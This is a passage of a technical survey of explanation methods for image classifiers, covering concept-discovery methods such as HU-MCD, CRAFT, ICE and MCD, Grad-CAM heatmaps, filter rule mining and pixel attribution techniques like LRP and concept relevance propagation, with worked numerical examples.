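Grobrügge and colleagues' method, HU-MCD, leaves each segment at its original size and position. It finds segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects, and keeps the most detailed set of outlines for each image, ignoring any that cover less than 1% of the image. It then runs the network being studied on one segment without filling the rest of the image with a colour.

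To do this, they adapted layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi introduced in 2023. The network receives the image together with a mask that marks the segment. At each layer, the technique keeps the activations that depend on the segment and discards those that depend only on pixels outside it, so the network effectively runs on an irregularly shaped input.

The segment's edge is difficult to handle because filters there cover some cells inside the segment and some outside. Suppose the segment is 10 cells wide and the filters are 3 cells wide. Keeping only the results from filters that fit entirely inside removes one cell from each side at every layer, so nothing is left after five layers. Keeping every result that touches the segment preserves it, but lets the values just outside affect those results. Balasubramanian and Feizi solve this by filling a narrow band around the segment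 with averages of the neighbouring pixels inside the segment.

This solution doesn't suit precise outlines. If a mask follows the edge of a tyre exactly, a band of similar colour around it can hide the tyre's shape. HU-MCD therefore starts masking only after the first layer has processed the unmasked image. In ResNet-50, whose first filters are 7 pixels wide, this lets in about 3 pixels of the surroundings on each side. For segments that cover more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD first shrinks the mask by the width of the filter. Otherwise, the edge of a large background segment could reveal the outline of the object that the mask removed. Grobrügge and colleagues describe this as a practical compromise.

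The researchers compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one study, 41 participants chose which of five concepts matched a highlighted region. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD. HU-MCD also did best when the researchers deleted concepts in order of importance and measured how fast the network's accuracy fell. Its lead over MCD was smaller when they instead inserted concepts into a masked image.

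These results don't show how much the masking helped, because HU-MCD also uses different segments from the other two methods. Grobrügge and colleagues think the segments explain why people could tell the concepts apart, since the Segment Anything Model learned from outlines that people had approved or drawn. Segments like these make the patches more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. If a filter responds to the boundary between a beak and the sky, a tool that separates objects will split that pattern between two segments.

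Masking avoids enlargement, stretching and most of the effect of a background colour, but it doesn't restore the surroundings that the original activation may have depended on.

Bianchi and colleagues avoid resizing more simply, by running only the network's convolutional layers on each rectangular crop. These layers can process an image of any size, so each crop keeps its own size and shape. Patterns also stay at their original size, but they are much closer to an edge. In VGG16, which they tested, a 64 × 64 crop gives a final feature map of 2 × 2 cells. The crop fills only 9% of each cell's receptive field, and padding fills the rest, a larger share than even a corner cell has in a full-size input. A small crop's activations may therefore be largely a response to its own border.

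### Concepts that reproduce the network's answers

Some researchers use "faithful" differently, to mean that a set of concepts contains enough information to reproduce the network's output. A method could do well by this measure and still display misleading patches.

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found that CRAFT's concepts can fail to preserve a network's predictions. They selected images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced the activations with CRAFT's approximation UWᵀ and ran the rest of the network. For photographs of trains, accuracy dropped from 100% to 40%. The approximation can be close to the original activations overall but lose the small differences that determine the prediction.

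Their method, FACE, adds a penalty to CRAFT's objective:

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

Here, h is the last part of the network, which turns activations into a prediction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, with zero meaning they are identical. λ sets the weight of the penalty. On ImageNet images, FACE reduced the divergence from 0.240 to 0.220 for ResNet-34 and from 0.400 to 0.221 for a smaller network, MobileNetV2. On photographs of faces, the divergence fell from 0.110 to 0.021 for ResNet-34.

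The penalty probably did not cause the improvement on ImageNet. In a separate test with ResNet-34, the average divergence was 0.302 for every value of λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is effectively zero, so the penalty made no visible difference even at 10⁻⁵, the value Bhusal and colleagues used on ImageNet when they varied the number of concepts. At 0.1, the divergence rose to 0.420. FACE also differs from CRAFT in how it searches for U and W, which might explain the improvement. The penalty could have caused the larger improvement on faces, since λ was far higher there.

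FACE cuts its patches with a 64-pixel sliding window, and the matrix A holds the activations for these crops. The penalty therefore preserves the network's predictions for the crops, but doesn't make them match its predictions for the original photographs. For people with grey hair, FACE's most important concept showed facial features, while CRAFT's showed hair. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. That may be true, but they would need to test it on whole photographs, for example by covering the hair and then the face.

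Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose a stricter test called SURF. They distrust deletion tests, partly because removing a concept can create an off-distribution input. SURF instead estimates the network's output from the explanation. For each class, it multiplies the strength of every concept in the image by that concept's importance and adds up the products. It then compares these scores with the network's scores for all classes, because an explanation can identify the top class correctly and still give the wrong scores for the others.

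The researchers tested SURF on a perfect explanation, built from the network's own final weights, and then randomised parts of it. SURF's error rose from zero, as expected. An older measure, from a concept method called ICE, gave a perfect score even when the importances were random, because it does not use them.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 that sorts images into about 100 classes, with five concepts per class. Misplaced probability is the share that would have to move between classes to match the network's prediction.

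| Explanation | Same top class as the network | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random concepts and importances | 1.3% | 88.3% |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 87.8% |
| ICE | 98.9% | 62.8% |
| MCD | 99.4% | 42.6% |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 19.5% |

CRAFT usually identifies the right class, but its probabilities are almost as far off as those of random concepts. Kumar and Ahuja attribute such failures partly to taking concepts from images of a single class, because those concepts don't describe images of other classes well. The test also uses CRAFT's importance scores as weights in a sum, although Fel and colleagues designed them to measure how much a concept makes the output vary. The poor result shows that a reader can't calculate the network's output from the scores this way, which is a narrower failing than having the wrong concepts.

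The comparison also shows that HU-MCD beats MCD only when both use few concepts. MCD becomes more accurate as the number of concepts grows, so the advantage that Grobrügge and colleagues found for HU-MCD with their deletion test does not hold in general.

SURF computes its score from the concept directions, their importances and the network's activations for whole images, so replacing the patches in a published figure wouldn't change the score. For example, a direction might respond to fine barring on wings in ordinary photographs, and its strength might help to predict the class correctly. Among enlarged crops, where fine bars have become broad bands, the same direction might respond most to fence posts or striped shirts. The concept would still pass the test, but the patches shown would lead people to give it the wrong name.

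## Taking patches from the network's response to the whole image

To avoid the mismatch between crops and photographs, a researcher can run the complete image through the network once instead of feeding it crops. The researcher then keeps the activations of a late layer and describes each patch by the activations at its position. A patch of wing gets the values that the filters produced over the wing in the actual photograph, at its normal size and sharpness. With the *ConceptExplainer* settings, this would also cut the number of network runs per class from 7,250 to 50.

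Some researchers reject this approach. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), which studies how concepts in one layer connect to those in the next, enlarges segments and runs them through the network with everything outside the segment set to zero. It does this to avoid whole-image activations, which could mix in information from outside the segment. The concern is fair, since those activations may depend on anything in the photograph.

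### Grad-CAM

A photograph contains thousands of possible patches. Meynen and colleagues choose among them using Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that support the network's answer.

Grad-CAM starts from the score y that the network gives a class, before it converts the scores into probabilities. For each feature map A_k in the last convolutional layer, it takes the gradient of y with respect to every cell and averages these gradients over the map's Z cells:

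α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_(i,j) ∂y/∂A_k(i,j)

The result is a single weight for the whole map. The heat at each cell is then the weighted sum of all the activations there, with negative totals set to zero:

heat(i,j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(i,j))

Suppose only two filters are active at a cell. One has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and the other has an activation of 5 and a weight of −0.2. The cell's heat is 2 − 1 = 1. *Grad-CAM* drops negative totals because they probably belong to other classes. It uses the last convolutional layer because that layer combines complex patterns with some remaining information about location. Upsampling then stretches the heatmap to the size of the image.

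ResNet-50 averages each map before its final step, so every cell of a map affects the score at the same rate and a single weight per map is exact. VGG16 has further layers that weight each cell separately. A filter's response might raise the "bird" score at the top of the image and have no effect at the bottom, but Grad-CAM would apply the same weight to both.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested how much this matters. They took a network much like VGG16, permanently cut the connections from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in its last feature maps, and trained it on ImageNet. The bottom 54 pixel rows of an image, 24% of its area, could then no longer affect the answer. The network still had the right class among its top five guesses 87% of the time. They then made 200 images with one animal in the part that could affect the answer and another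 of the same kind in the bottom strip.

Grad-CAM's heatmaps highlighted the invisible animals. The researchers measured this by dividing the heatmap's size inside the strip by its overall size, where size is the square root of the summed squares. Grad-CAM scored 23% on images joined from two photographs and 22% on images from a generator. An even heatmap would score 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part, but it still marked pixels that could not have mattered. Six related methods scored between 19% and 56%.

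Only HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient rather than the map's average gradient, scored zero. But its heatmaps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, much of which could affect the answer. The five connected rows of cells line up with roughly the top 80 pixel rows, but their receptive fields reach down to row 170. Even with exact weights, a heatmap is misleading if it shows each cell's influence only on the pixels directly beneath it.

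### Choosing the windows

Meynen and colleagues make a Grad-CAM heatmap for the class the network predicts and stretch it to the size of the image. They place square windows of ω × ω pixels at random positions and score each window by adding up the heat inside it. They keep the window with the highest score, set its heat to zero and repeat until they have k windows.

Setting the heat to zero prevents duplicates and lets the method find separate regions, such as a bird's head and its tail. This works less well if the windows are small. In the bird example, upsampling turned one active cell into a bump 64 pixels across. If Grad-CAM produced the same heat pattern, a 32-pixel window centred on the peak would hold only 56% of the heat. The next few windows would probably come from the rim of the same bump and show nearly the same part of the bird. Meynen and colleagues do not report ω or k, so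 it is hard to tell how often this happens.

A hot window may have no effect on the network's answer, so the researchers check each one. They set the window's pixels to zero, run the altered image through the network and record the class score. They add windows to the final list until the score changes by less than 0.1 from one altered image to the next.

Their description doesn't make clear whether the blank areas accumulate. They call the procedure incremental but also write that each window alters the image independently. If the blank areas accumulate, a small change means the latest window adds little, which is a sensible reason to stop. If the researchers instead blank each window separately in the original image, two equally important windows would produce similar scores and end the search too early.

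To describe a window, the researchers return to the activations from the unaltered image. They stretch every filter's feature map to the size of the image, crop it to the window and add up the values inside. They then list the filters with the highest sums (they tried 5, 10 and 25) along with the predicted class. The patch a person eventually sees is the window cut from the image, and the network never processes it separately.

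### Finding rules in the lists

The remaining steps treat each list like a shopping receipt and apply a technique that retailers use to find products that people buy together. *Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations* (2015) had already applied this technique to vision networks, but it computed the activations from cropped patches.

The technique relies on two quantities, support and confidence. The support of a set of filters is the share of lists that contain all of them. The confidence of a rule such as "filters 12 and 40 → blue jay" is the share labeled "blue jay" among the lists that contain both filters.

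Meynen and colleagues first search each class for sets of filters with a support above 0.5. They then recalculate the support of these sets across the lists of all classes, because a set that is common in one class may be common everywhere. They form rules that lead from filters to a class, score each rule by multiplying its support by its confidence, and keep the ten highest-scoring rules per class.

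Here is an invented example with ten patches and three filters per list.

| Patch | Strongest filters | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 40, 88 | Blue jay |
| 2 | 12, 40, 51 | Blue jay |
| 3 | 12, 40, 88 | Blue jay |
| 4 | 12, 40, 63 | Blue jay |
| 5 | 40, 51, 70 | Blue jay |
| 6 | 12, 70, 95 | Magpie |
| 7 | 40, 51, 95 | Magpie |
| 8 | 12, 63, 95 | Magpie |
| 9 | 40, 88, 95 | Magpie |
| 10 | 63, 70, 95 | Magpie |

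Filter 12 appears in four of the five blue jay lists, filter 40 in all five, and the two together in four, so their supports within the class are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. No other set of filters has a support above 0.5 in this class. Among the magpie lists, only filter 95 has a support above 0.5.

The next table gives the resulting rules. A rule's support here is the share of all ten lists that contain both its filters and its class.

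| Rule | Support | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 → blue jay | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 40 → blue jay | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 12 and 40 → blue jay | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 95 → magpie | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0.50 |

Filter 40 is on every blue jay list but also on two magpie lists. Requiring filter 12 as well loses one blue jay patch and excludes all the magpies, so the pair scores higher than either filter alone. The researcher would display patches 1 to 4 to illustrate this rule.

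The same set of filters can produce rules for several classes. In ResNet-50, filters 1583 and 1634 grouped patches of Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs. A pair in VGG16 grouped artichokes, pineapples, figs, sea anemones and bees. Another ResNet-50 pair returned mostly fish but also two ambulances. Meynen and colleagues conclude that these filters encode patterns shared by very different objects. That is plausible, but viewers have to guess what pattern the fish and ambulances share.

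### Removing the filters

To test the rules, Meynen and colleagues set the activations of each class's filters to zero, measured the network's accuracy on images of that class, and averaged the results over all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

They compared their method with an earlier one from *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2017). The earlier method uses a technique called μ-lasso, which summarises each filter's response to an image as one number and predicts the class from a weighted sum of these numbers. A limit on the total size of the weights forces most of them to zero, and the filters with non-zero weights count as relevant.

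| How the filters were chosen | Average filters removed | VGG16 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0 | 71.6% | 76.1% |
| At random | 10.0 | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| μ-lasso | 5.4 | 50.5% | 69.7% |
| Rules, 5 filters per list | 6.8 | 55.2% | 71.1% |
| Rules, 10 filters per list | 10.2 | 45.7% | 68.6% |
| Rules, 25 filters per list | 8.8 | 53.9% | 71.3% |

Both methods find filters that matter, since removing ten random filters has almost no effect. The version with ten filters per list causes the largest drop, which Meynen and colleagues present as evidence of its efficiency. But it removes about ten filters per class, while μ-lasso removes about five. The version with five filters per list is a closer match, and it causes a smaller drop than μ-lasso on both networks even though it removes more filters. The results therefore don't show that the rules pick out important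 filters better than the older method.

Meynen and colleagues also restricted μ-lasso to the last convolutional layer so that both methods used the same pool of filters. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out part of the older method. In their experiments, Oramas and colleagues reduced accuracy more when they chose features from all layers than from the convolutional layers alone.

For each of the three rule-based versions, the average number of filters removed is the same for both networks to two decimal places. This is puzzling because VGG16's last convolutional layer has 512 filters while ResNet-50's has 2,048. Meynen and colleagues do not explain it.

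A more basic limitation is that the experiment tests the filters, not the patches. Shifting every displayed patch by 30 pixels after mining the rules would leave the accuracies unchanged. Testing the patches would require altering the pixels inside them and measuring whether the listed filters responded less. Meynen and colleagues also didn't compare their lists with lists from enlarged crops, so the use of whole-image activations is supported only by the argument about unfamiliar inputs.

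### Problems that whole-image activations leave unsolved

The method still relies on upsampling to match cells to pixels, even though each cell in VGG16's last convolutional layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide.

In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) changed an image in 500 small steps to push all the activations at one cell towards zero, then mapped which pixels had changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some cells in the 7 × 7 map of a ResNet-101 depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. Among the face recognition networks, cells in the shallowest one depended on areas close to their own positions, but cells in the top row of two deeper ones depended on the middle of the face.

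These are a few illustrated examples, so they don't show how common large shifts are. Upsampling can also exaggerate the size of a region. Oramas and colleagues compared upsampled maps with finer heatmaps traced back through the network, and found that the upsampled maps made the network appear to focus on a larger area. A shifted or enlarged region can make the patch wrong even when every activation behind it is genuine.

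Context dependence is also as much of a problem as before, because a list of filters doesn't show what else in the photograph they depended on. The blanking step doesn't solve this, because it measures the class score, not the filters. It can show that a patch of grass affected the answer, but not that the grass alone was enough to activate the filters on the patch's list.

Blanking also brings back off-distribution inputs, which the method was designed to avoid. Zhang and Günther warn that the sharp edges of blank squares may resemble features of some class. This does less harm than enlarging crops, because most of the photograph is intact and the altered images only determine which windows to keep, while the lists of filters still come from the original image. Blanking can catch some of Grad-CAM's mistakes, since covering a region that the network can't use would leave the score unchanged.

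### ICE: factorising the feature maps

The method of Meynen and colleagues describes a patch by its strongest individual filters. Other methods look for combinations of filters.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, developed ICE as a replacement for ACE. ICE runs complete images of one class through the network and treats every cell of the last feature map as a separate example. With 100 images and a 7 × 7 map, ResNet-50 gives 4,900 cells with 2,048 activations each. ICE arranges these in a matrix V and factorises it without negative entries, as CRAFT does:

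V = SP + U

Each row of P is a concept, which is a direction in the space of the 2,048 filters. S gives the strength of each concept at each cell, and U is the remainder that the concepts don't capture. CRAFT averages over all the cells of an enlarged crop, whereas ICE keeps the cells of the whole image separate, so ICE already has a map of where each concept is active.

In ResNet-50, the class score is a weighted sum of the averaged activations, so ICE can calculate a fixed weight for each concept. If a concept has an average strength of 0.3 over the image and a weight of 10, it adds 3 to the score. The contributions of all the concepts and the remainder, plus a constant, add up exactly to the network's score.

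To illustrate a concept, ICE picks the images with the highest average strength. It rescales the concept's map so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, enlarges it and highlights everything above 0.5. For a single active cell, this is much like keeping everything above half the peak, as in the bird example. Because of the rescaling, some region always passes the threshold, even in an image that barely contains the concept. This matters little for the chosen examples, where the concept is strong, but it could mislead someone who uses the same display to explain a new photograph.

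Zhang and colleagues compared ICE's factorisation with clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. PCA reproduced the network's predictions best, ICE's factorisation was a close second, and clustering did worst. In a separate test, 157 participants saw highlighted regions and chose which of five concepts each belonged to. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they were right 74% of the time with ICE's factorisation, 66% with clustering and 38% with PCA. ICE's advantage over clustering was statistically significant for only one of the three networks tested. People who saw the PCA concepts were still about as confident as the others (78%).

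The clustering that stood in for ACE in this comparison also used whole-image feature maps. The study is therefore evidence about how to group activations, but it does not show whether whole images are better than crops.

A newer comparison doesn't settle this either. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) inserted and deleted concepts in order of importance for 500 ImageNet classes. ICE scored 0.545 for deletion, compared with 0.808 for CRAFT and 0.939 for FACE, where a higher score means that removing the top concepts did more damage. For insertion, ICE and CRAFT differed by only 0.011. Using whole images alone doesn't explain ICE's low deletion score, because their own method, LAD, also factorises the cells of whole images and scored 0.902.

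LAD finds its concepts differently from ICE. A language model suggests names such as "pointy ears", CLIP rates how well each name fits each location, and LAD learns a direction for each name. The ranking of the methods also depends on the test, since ICE did better than CRAFT in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison.

### MCD: concepts with several directions

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) also starts from the activations at each cell of complete images. It differs from ICE mainly in letting a concept have many directions. A network might represent dog fur with one direction for colour, another for length and several for texture, and a method limited to one direction per concept would have to split fur into several concepts.

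MCD takes a random sample of cells and tries to write each cell's activations as a combination of those of a few others. Cells whose activations can be built from each other's go into the same cluster. PCA then finds the main directions within each cluster, which together form one concept. The complement contains every direction that the concepts leave out.

MCD can then split the activations φ at any cell of a new image into one part per concept:

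φ = φ¹ + φ² + … + φ^complement

The length of each part measures how strongly the concept is present at that cell. Multiplying the part by the class weights gives the amount it adds to the class score. MCD maps each quantity and stretches the map to the size of the image by linear interpolation. To illustrate a concept, it picks the images where the concept reaches the highest value at any cell and draws contour lines on them at 0.5 and 0.4 of the scale. For a photograph of a police van, the most important concepts seemed to correspond to the van's windows and livery.

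The contributions of all the concepts and the complement add up to exactly the class score, apart from a constant. Vielhaben and colleagues call this completeness and say that it guarantees a link between the explanation and the network. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because randomly chosen directions would give an equally exact sum as long as they and the complement covered the whole space without overlapping. The share of the class weights that the concepts cover without the complement is more informative. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts covered 89% in one ResNet-50 but 49% in another trained with a newer procedure.

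In most of their experiments, the researchers used enough concepts to cover 50%. MCD needed 4.8 concepts on average, compared with 146.7 for PCA. They label the PCA version "ICE", but Zhang and colleagues recommend the non-negative factorisation, so the comparison is weak evidence about ICE in its usual form. MCD's concepts are much larger, averaging 44 directions each. MCD therefore uses more directions in total, but a person has fewer concepts to look at.

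Vielhaben and colleagues also ran a deletion test. They assigned each image location to its strongest concept, removed the concepts' regions in order of importance, and filled the gaps by extending the surrounding image, which looks more natural than grey patches. For the same share of pixels removed, accuracy fell faster with MCD than with ACE. This is better evidence about the displayed regions than the filter-removal test because it alters the pixels, but it still measures only the network's answer. If removing a region of fur causes an error, the fur mattered to the classification, but the activation of the "fur" concept may have depended partly on the dog's face.

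The researchers acknowledge that these maps make sense only if locations in the feature map correspond to locations in the image. They consider this correspondence built into convolutional networks, but Zhang and Günther's examples show that it can be loose in deep ones. This problem affects ICE and MCD as much as the method of Meynen and colleagues.

All three methods, however, use upsampling only to draw the patch. A researcher could keep the same rules or concepts and replace the upsampled map with one that traces each activation back through the earlier layers. Oramas and colleagues already did this for the filters that μ-lasso selected.

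## Tracing an activation back to the pixels that caused it

Tracing starts from a single number, the target, such as the activation of one filter at one cell. An attribution method scores every pixel by its contribution to that number, and the researcher cuts the patch around the pixels with the highest scores. In the bird example, the patch would depend on how the network processed the beak, the branch and the sky, rather than only on the active cell's position in the grid.

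Xu-Darme and colleagues trace activations back to pixels in networks that use prototypes. They find the cell where a new image best matches a prototype, compute an attribution map for the similarity score at that cell, and crop the image to the pixels with the highest values. In one of their examples, the upsampled patches suggested that the network was comparing tree branches, while the attribution maps showed that it was also using the bird.

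*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates filters in a similar way. The researchers crop an image to the receptive field of the filter's most active cell, map the filter's response, smooth the map and black out the parts of the image where the map falls below 40% of its peak. One filter's top images included a field of flowers, but the map showed that the filter had responded to red and orange pots near a corner. The researchers admit that striking details in the uncropped images had distracted them.

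Both procedures replace upsampling with a map computed from the network itself, although the researcher still has to choose a threshold.

### Gradients

The simplest attribution map shows the gradient of the activation a with respect to each pixel value x_p. Luo and colleagues averaged such gradients over many images, but a patch needs the gradients for one photograph. A pixel can have a steep gradient but a value so small that it contributed almost nothing, so many researchers multiply the two:

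share_p = x_p · ∂a/∂x_p

Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by making N copies of the image, adding different random noise g_n to each, and averaging the gradients:

SmoothGrad_p = (1/N) · Σ_n ∂a/∂x_p, computed at x + g_n

Xu-Darme and colleagues multiply this average by the pixel values as well.

A drawback of the multiplication is that a pixel with a value of zero never gets a share. After normalisation, zero means average colour. If the bird's beak were close to that average, it would get almost no share even if the activation depended on its shape.

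### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network one layer at a time. The quantity it divides up is called relevance, and it starts out equal to the target activation. Suppose unit i has activation a_i and feeds into unit j through a connection with weight w_ij. It contributes z_ij = a_i · w_ij to unit j, whose total input is z_j. The basic rule gives unit i the same fraction of unit j's relevance:

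R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Each unit adds up the relevance it receives from the units above it and passes the sum down by the same rule, until the relevance reaches the pixels. The fractions for each unit j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

A toy network with three pixels, whose values are 2, 1 and 3, shows how this tracing works. Unit A adds twice the first pixel to twice the second, which gives 6. Unit B subtracts the second pixel from the third, which gives 2. Both units set negative results to zero. The target is A + 2B, or 10.

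Unit A contributed 6 to the target and unit B contributed 4, so these are their relevances. Two-thirds of A's input came from pixel 1 and one-third from pixel 2, so pixel 1 receives 4 and pixel 2 receives 2. Unit B's input of 2 consists of 3 from pixel 3 and −1 from pixel 2, so pixel 3 receives 6 and pixel 2 receives −2.

| Pixel | Value | Relevance through A | Relevance through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
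| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Pixel 2 gets a total of zero because its effects through the two units cancel out, even though both units used it.

Gradient times input gives the same answer here. The gradients are 2, 0 and 2, and multiplying them by the pixel values gives 4, 0 and 6. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that basic LRP matches gradient times input in any network whose units work like these and have no biases. Most standard networks have biases, which are constants that units add to their inputs, and these take a share of the relevance that never reaches a pixel. The fractions can also become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Achtibat and colleagues therefore follow the common practice of using modified rules in different parts of the network.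 This makes the maps more stable, but the patch then depends partly on which rules the researcher chose.

### A rule for prototypes

Prototype networks need an extra rule because a similarity score is not a weighted sum. ProtoPNet calculates it as

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the activations at a cell and the prototype, and ε is a small constant. The score is highest when there is no difference between them, which leaves LRP with no contributions to divide. Plain gradients fail as well, because the slope is zero at the peak. This happens whenever ProtoPNet displays the training image that a prototype came from, since the prototype is an exact copy of the activations at one of its cells. SmoothGrad avoids the problem because the noisy copies no longer match exactly.

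*This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) introduced prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which adds a rule for the similarity layer and then continues with LRP down to the pixels. One example is a photograph of a horse galloping on grass, with a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner. ProtoPNet's upsampled map highlighted that corner, so the network could have been using the grass, the text or both. PRP gave high relevance to parts of the text. On a second photograph, the upsampled map spread over the whole image, while PRP again highlighted the watermark.

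With only a patch of grass and text, a user could see that something was wrong but not what to fix. The finer PRP map suggests that the watermark is responsible. This is still a hypothesis, which the user could test by erasing the watermark and checking whether the similarity score falls.

Gautam and colleagues used the PRP maps to find and remove training images with artefacts such as the watermark. ProtoPNet also allows individual prototypes to be deleted, but the maps showed traces of these artefacts in most of the prototypes of an affected class, so deleting a few would not have helped.

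### Following one concept at a time

An ordinary LRP map for a class adds together everything the network used. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, separates these contributions by letting relevance pass only through chosen units:

R_(i←j) = m_j · (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here, m_j is 1 for the chosen units and 0 for the others in the same layer. If the researcher chooses only unit B in the toy network, pixel 2 gets −2 and pixel 3 gets 6. This map shows that pixel 2 lowered B's activation, which the combined map hid.

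CRP can start from a filter's own activation, to show what the filter responded to, or from a class score, to show where the filter's response affected that score. In a photograph of a dog, the combined map for "dog" was brightest around the eye. CRP showed that a "fur" filter contributed more than an "eye" filter, but the fur filter's relevance was spread over many more pixels, so a patch cut at the brightest point would have shown the eye, the less important feature.

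Achtibat and colleagues also use relevance to choose which images illustrate a filter. Their method, relevance maximisation, picks the images where the filter contributed most to the network's answer, whereas the usual method picks those with the highest activations.

Suppose filter A has activation f, filter B has activation g, and a unit in the next layer computes f − g, with negative results set to zero. In one photograph, f is 10 and g is 12, so the result is zero and filter A has no relevance. In another, f is 4 and g is 1, so the result is 3. If the unit's relevance is the full 3, filter A's relevance is (4/3) · 3 = 4. Choosing by relevance would therefore display the second photograph for filter A, even though its activation is higher in the first.

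The same thing happens in real networks. One VGG16 filter activated most strongly on brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but it had the highest relevance for alligators, limousines and crocodiles. In the image where its relevance was highest, an alligator, it was the second most relevant filter in its layer. In the image that activated it most, an ambulance, it ranked 27th and accounted for only 0.8% of the relevance. The network seems to use the filter mainly for grey, scaly textures, although coarse patterns in strong colours activate it more.

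Another filter responded most strongly to thin white lines, such as whiskers and spider webs, but the images chosen by relevance mostly showed lettering. This led the researchers to discover watermarks in several ImageNet classes, including safes, whistles and can openers. For one photograph of a safe, they set the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another. They concluded that the watermark had helped the network recognise the safe but wasn't necessary.

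These interpretations rely on people looking at images and naming what they have in common. A case from the first layer of a bird classifier is easier to check, because the weights there apply directly to colours. Two filters responded strongly to green, but one had its highest relevance on yellow feathers. Its weights confirmed that it also responded strongly to yellow, which is a mixture of red and green light. Blue suppressed this filter, but adding red to green barely lowered its activation, whereas red strongly suppressed the other filter.

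The patches chosen by activation and those chosen by relevance can both be faithful. The cars and bananas show what excites the filter, and the alligators show what the network uses it for. Showing only the alligators would hide that a banana could activate the filter even more strongly. Achtibat and colleagues sensibly suggest looking at both sets. Relevance also depends on the chosen class and on the LRP rules, so any faults in those rules affect it too.

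### Maps that ignore the network

An attribution map can look convincing while revealing little about the network. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, working from the output back towards the input. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change substantially when those weights are replaced.

They applied the test to several methods and networks. In one example, the network Inception v3 classified a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes both guided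 methods as essentially edge detectors. They outline the bird because it has edges, regardless of what the network has learned.

With gradient times input, the shape of the bird remained visible after many layers had become random, because multiplying by the pixel values puts the picture back into the map. However, the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map. Researchers who ignore the signs and crop to the largest values could therefore get much the same patch from a random network as from a trained one. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, behaved similarly.

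Methods also disagree. Even in the toy network, plain gradients rank pixels 1 and 3 equally, while gradient times input ranks pixel 3 well above pixel 1. Both rankings come from the same weights and image, so we can't tell which to trust from how convincing a patch looks. Xu-Darme and colleagues excluded Guided Backpropagation because of the randomisation results, and SmoothGrad and PRP did better than upsampling in their deletion tests.

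*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the randomisation test is limited because its result depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in a trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random network. If an image contains only one bird on a plain background, any map has little else to highlight, so similar maps from the two networks are weaker evidence of a fault.

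Passing the test proves even less, because a meaningless pattern that happened to change with the weights would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) concludes that its maps highlight what the network really uses because they changed greatly when the weights were randomized, but that result isn't enough to support the conclusion.

Researchers would also need to adapt the test for patches. Adebayo and colleagues examined maps of class scores, but a filter's activation does not depend on the layers above it, so randomising has to begin at the filter's own layer. Researchers would then check whether the cropped patch moves.

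### Building the sum into the network

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds the network from layers called B-cos transforms. These make each activation an exact sum of pixel contributions, so there is no need to choose an attribution method.

An ordinary unit multiplies its input x by its weights, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. A B-cos unit has no bias, and its weights ŵ always have a length of 1. It computes

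output = (ŵ · x) · |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

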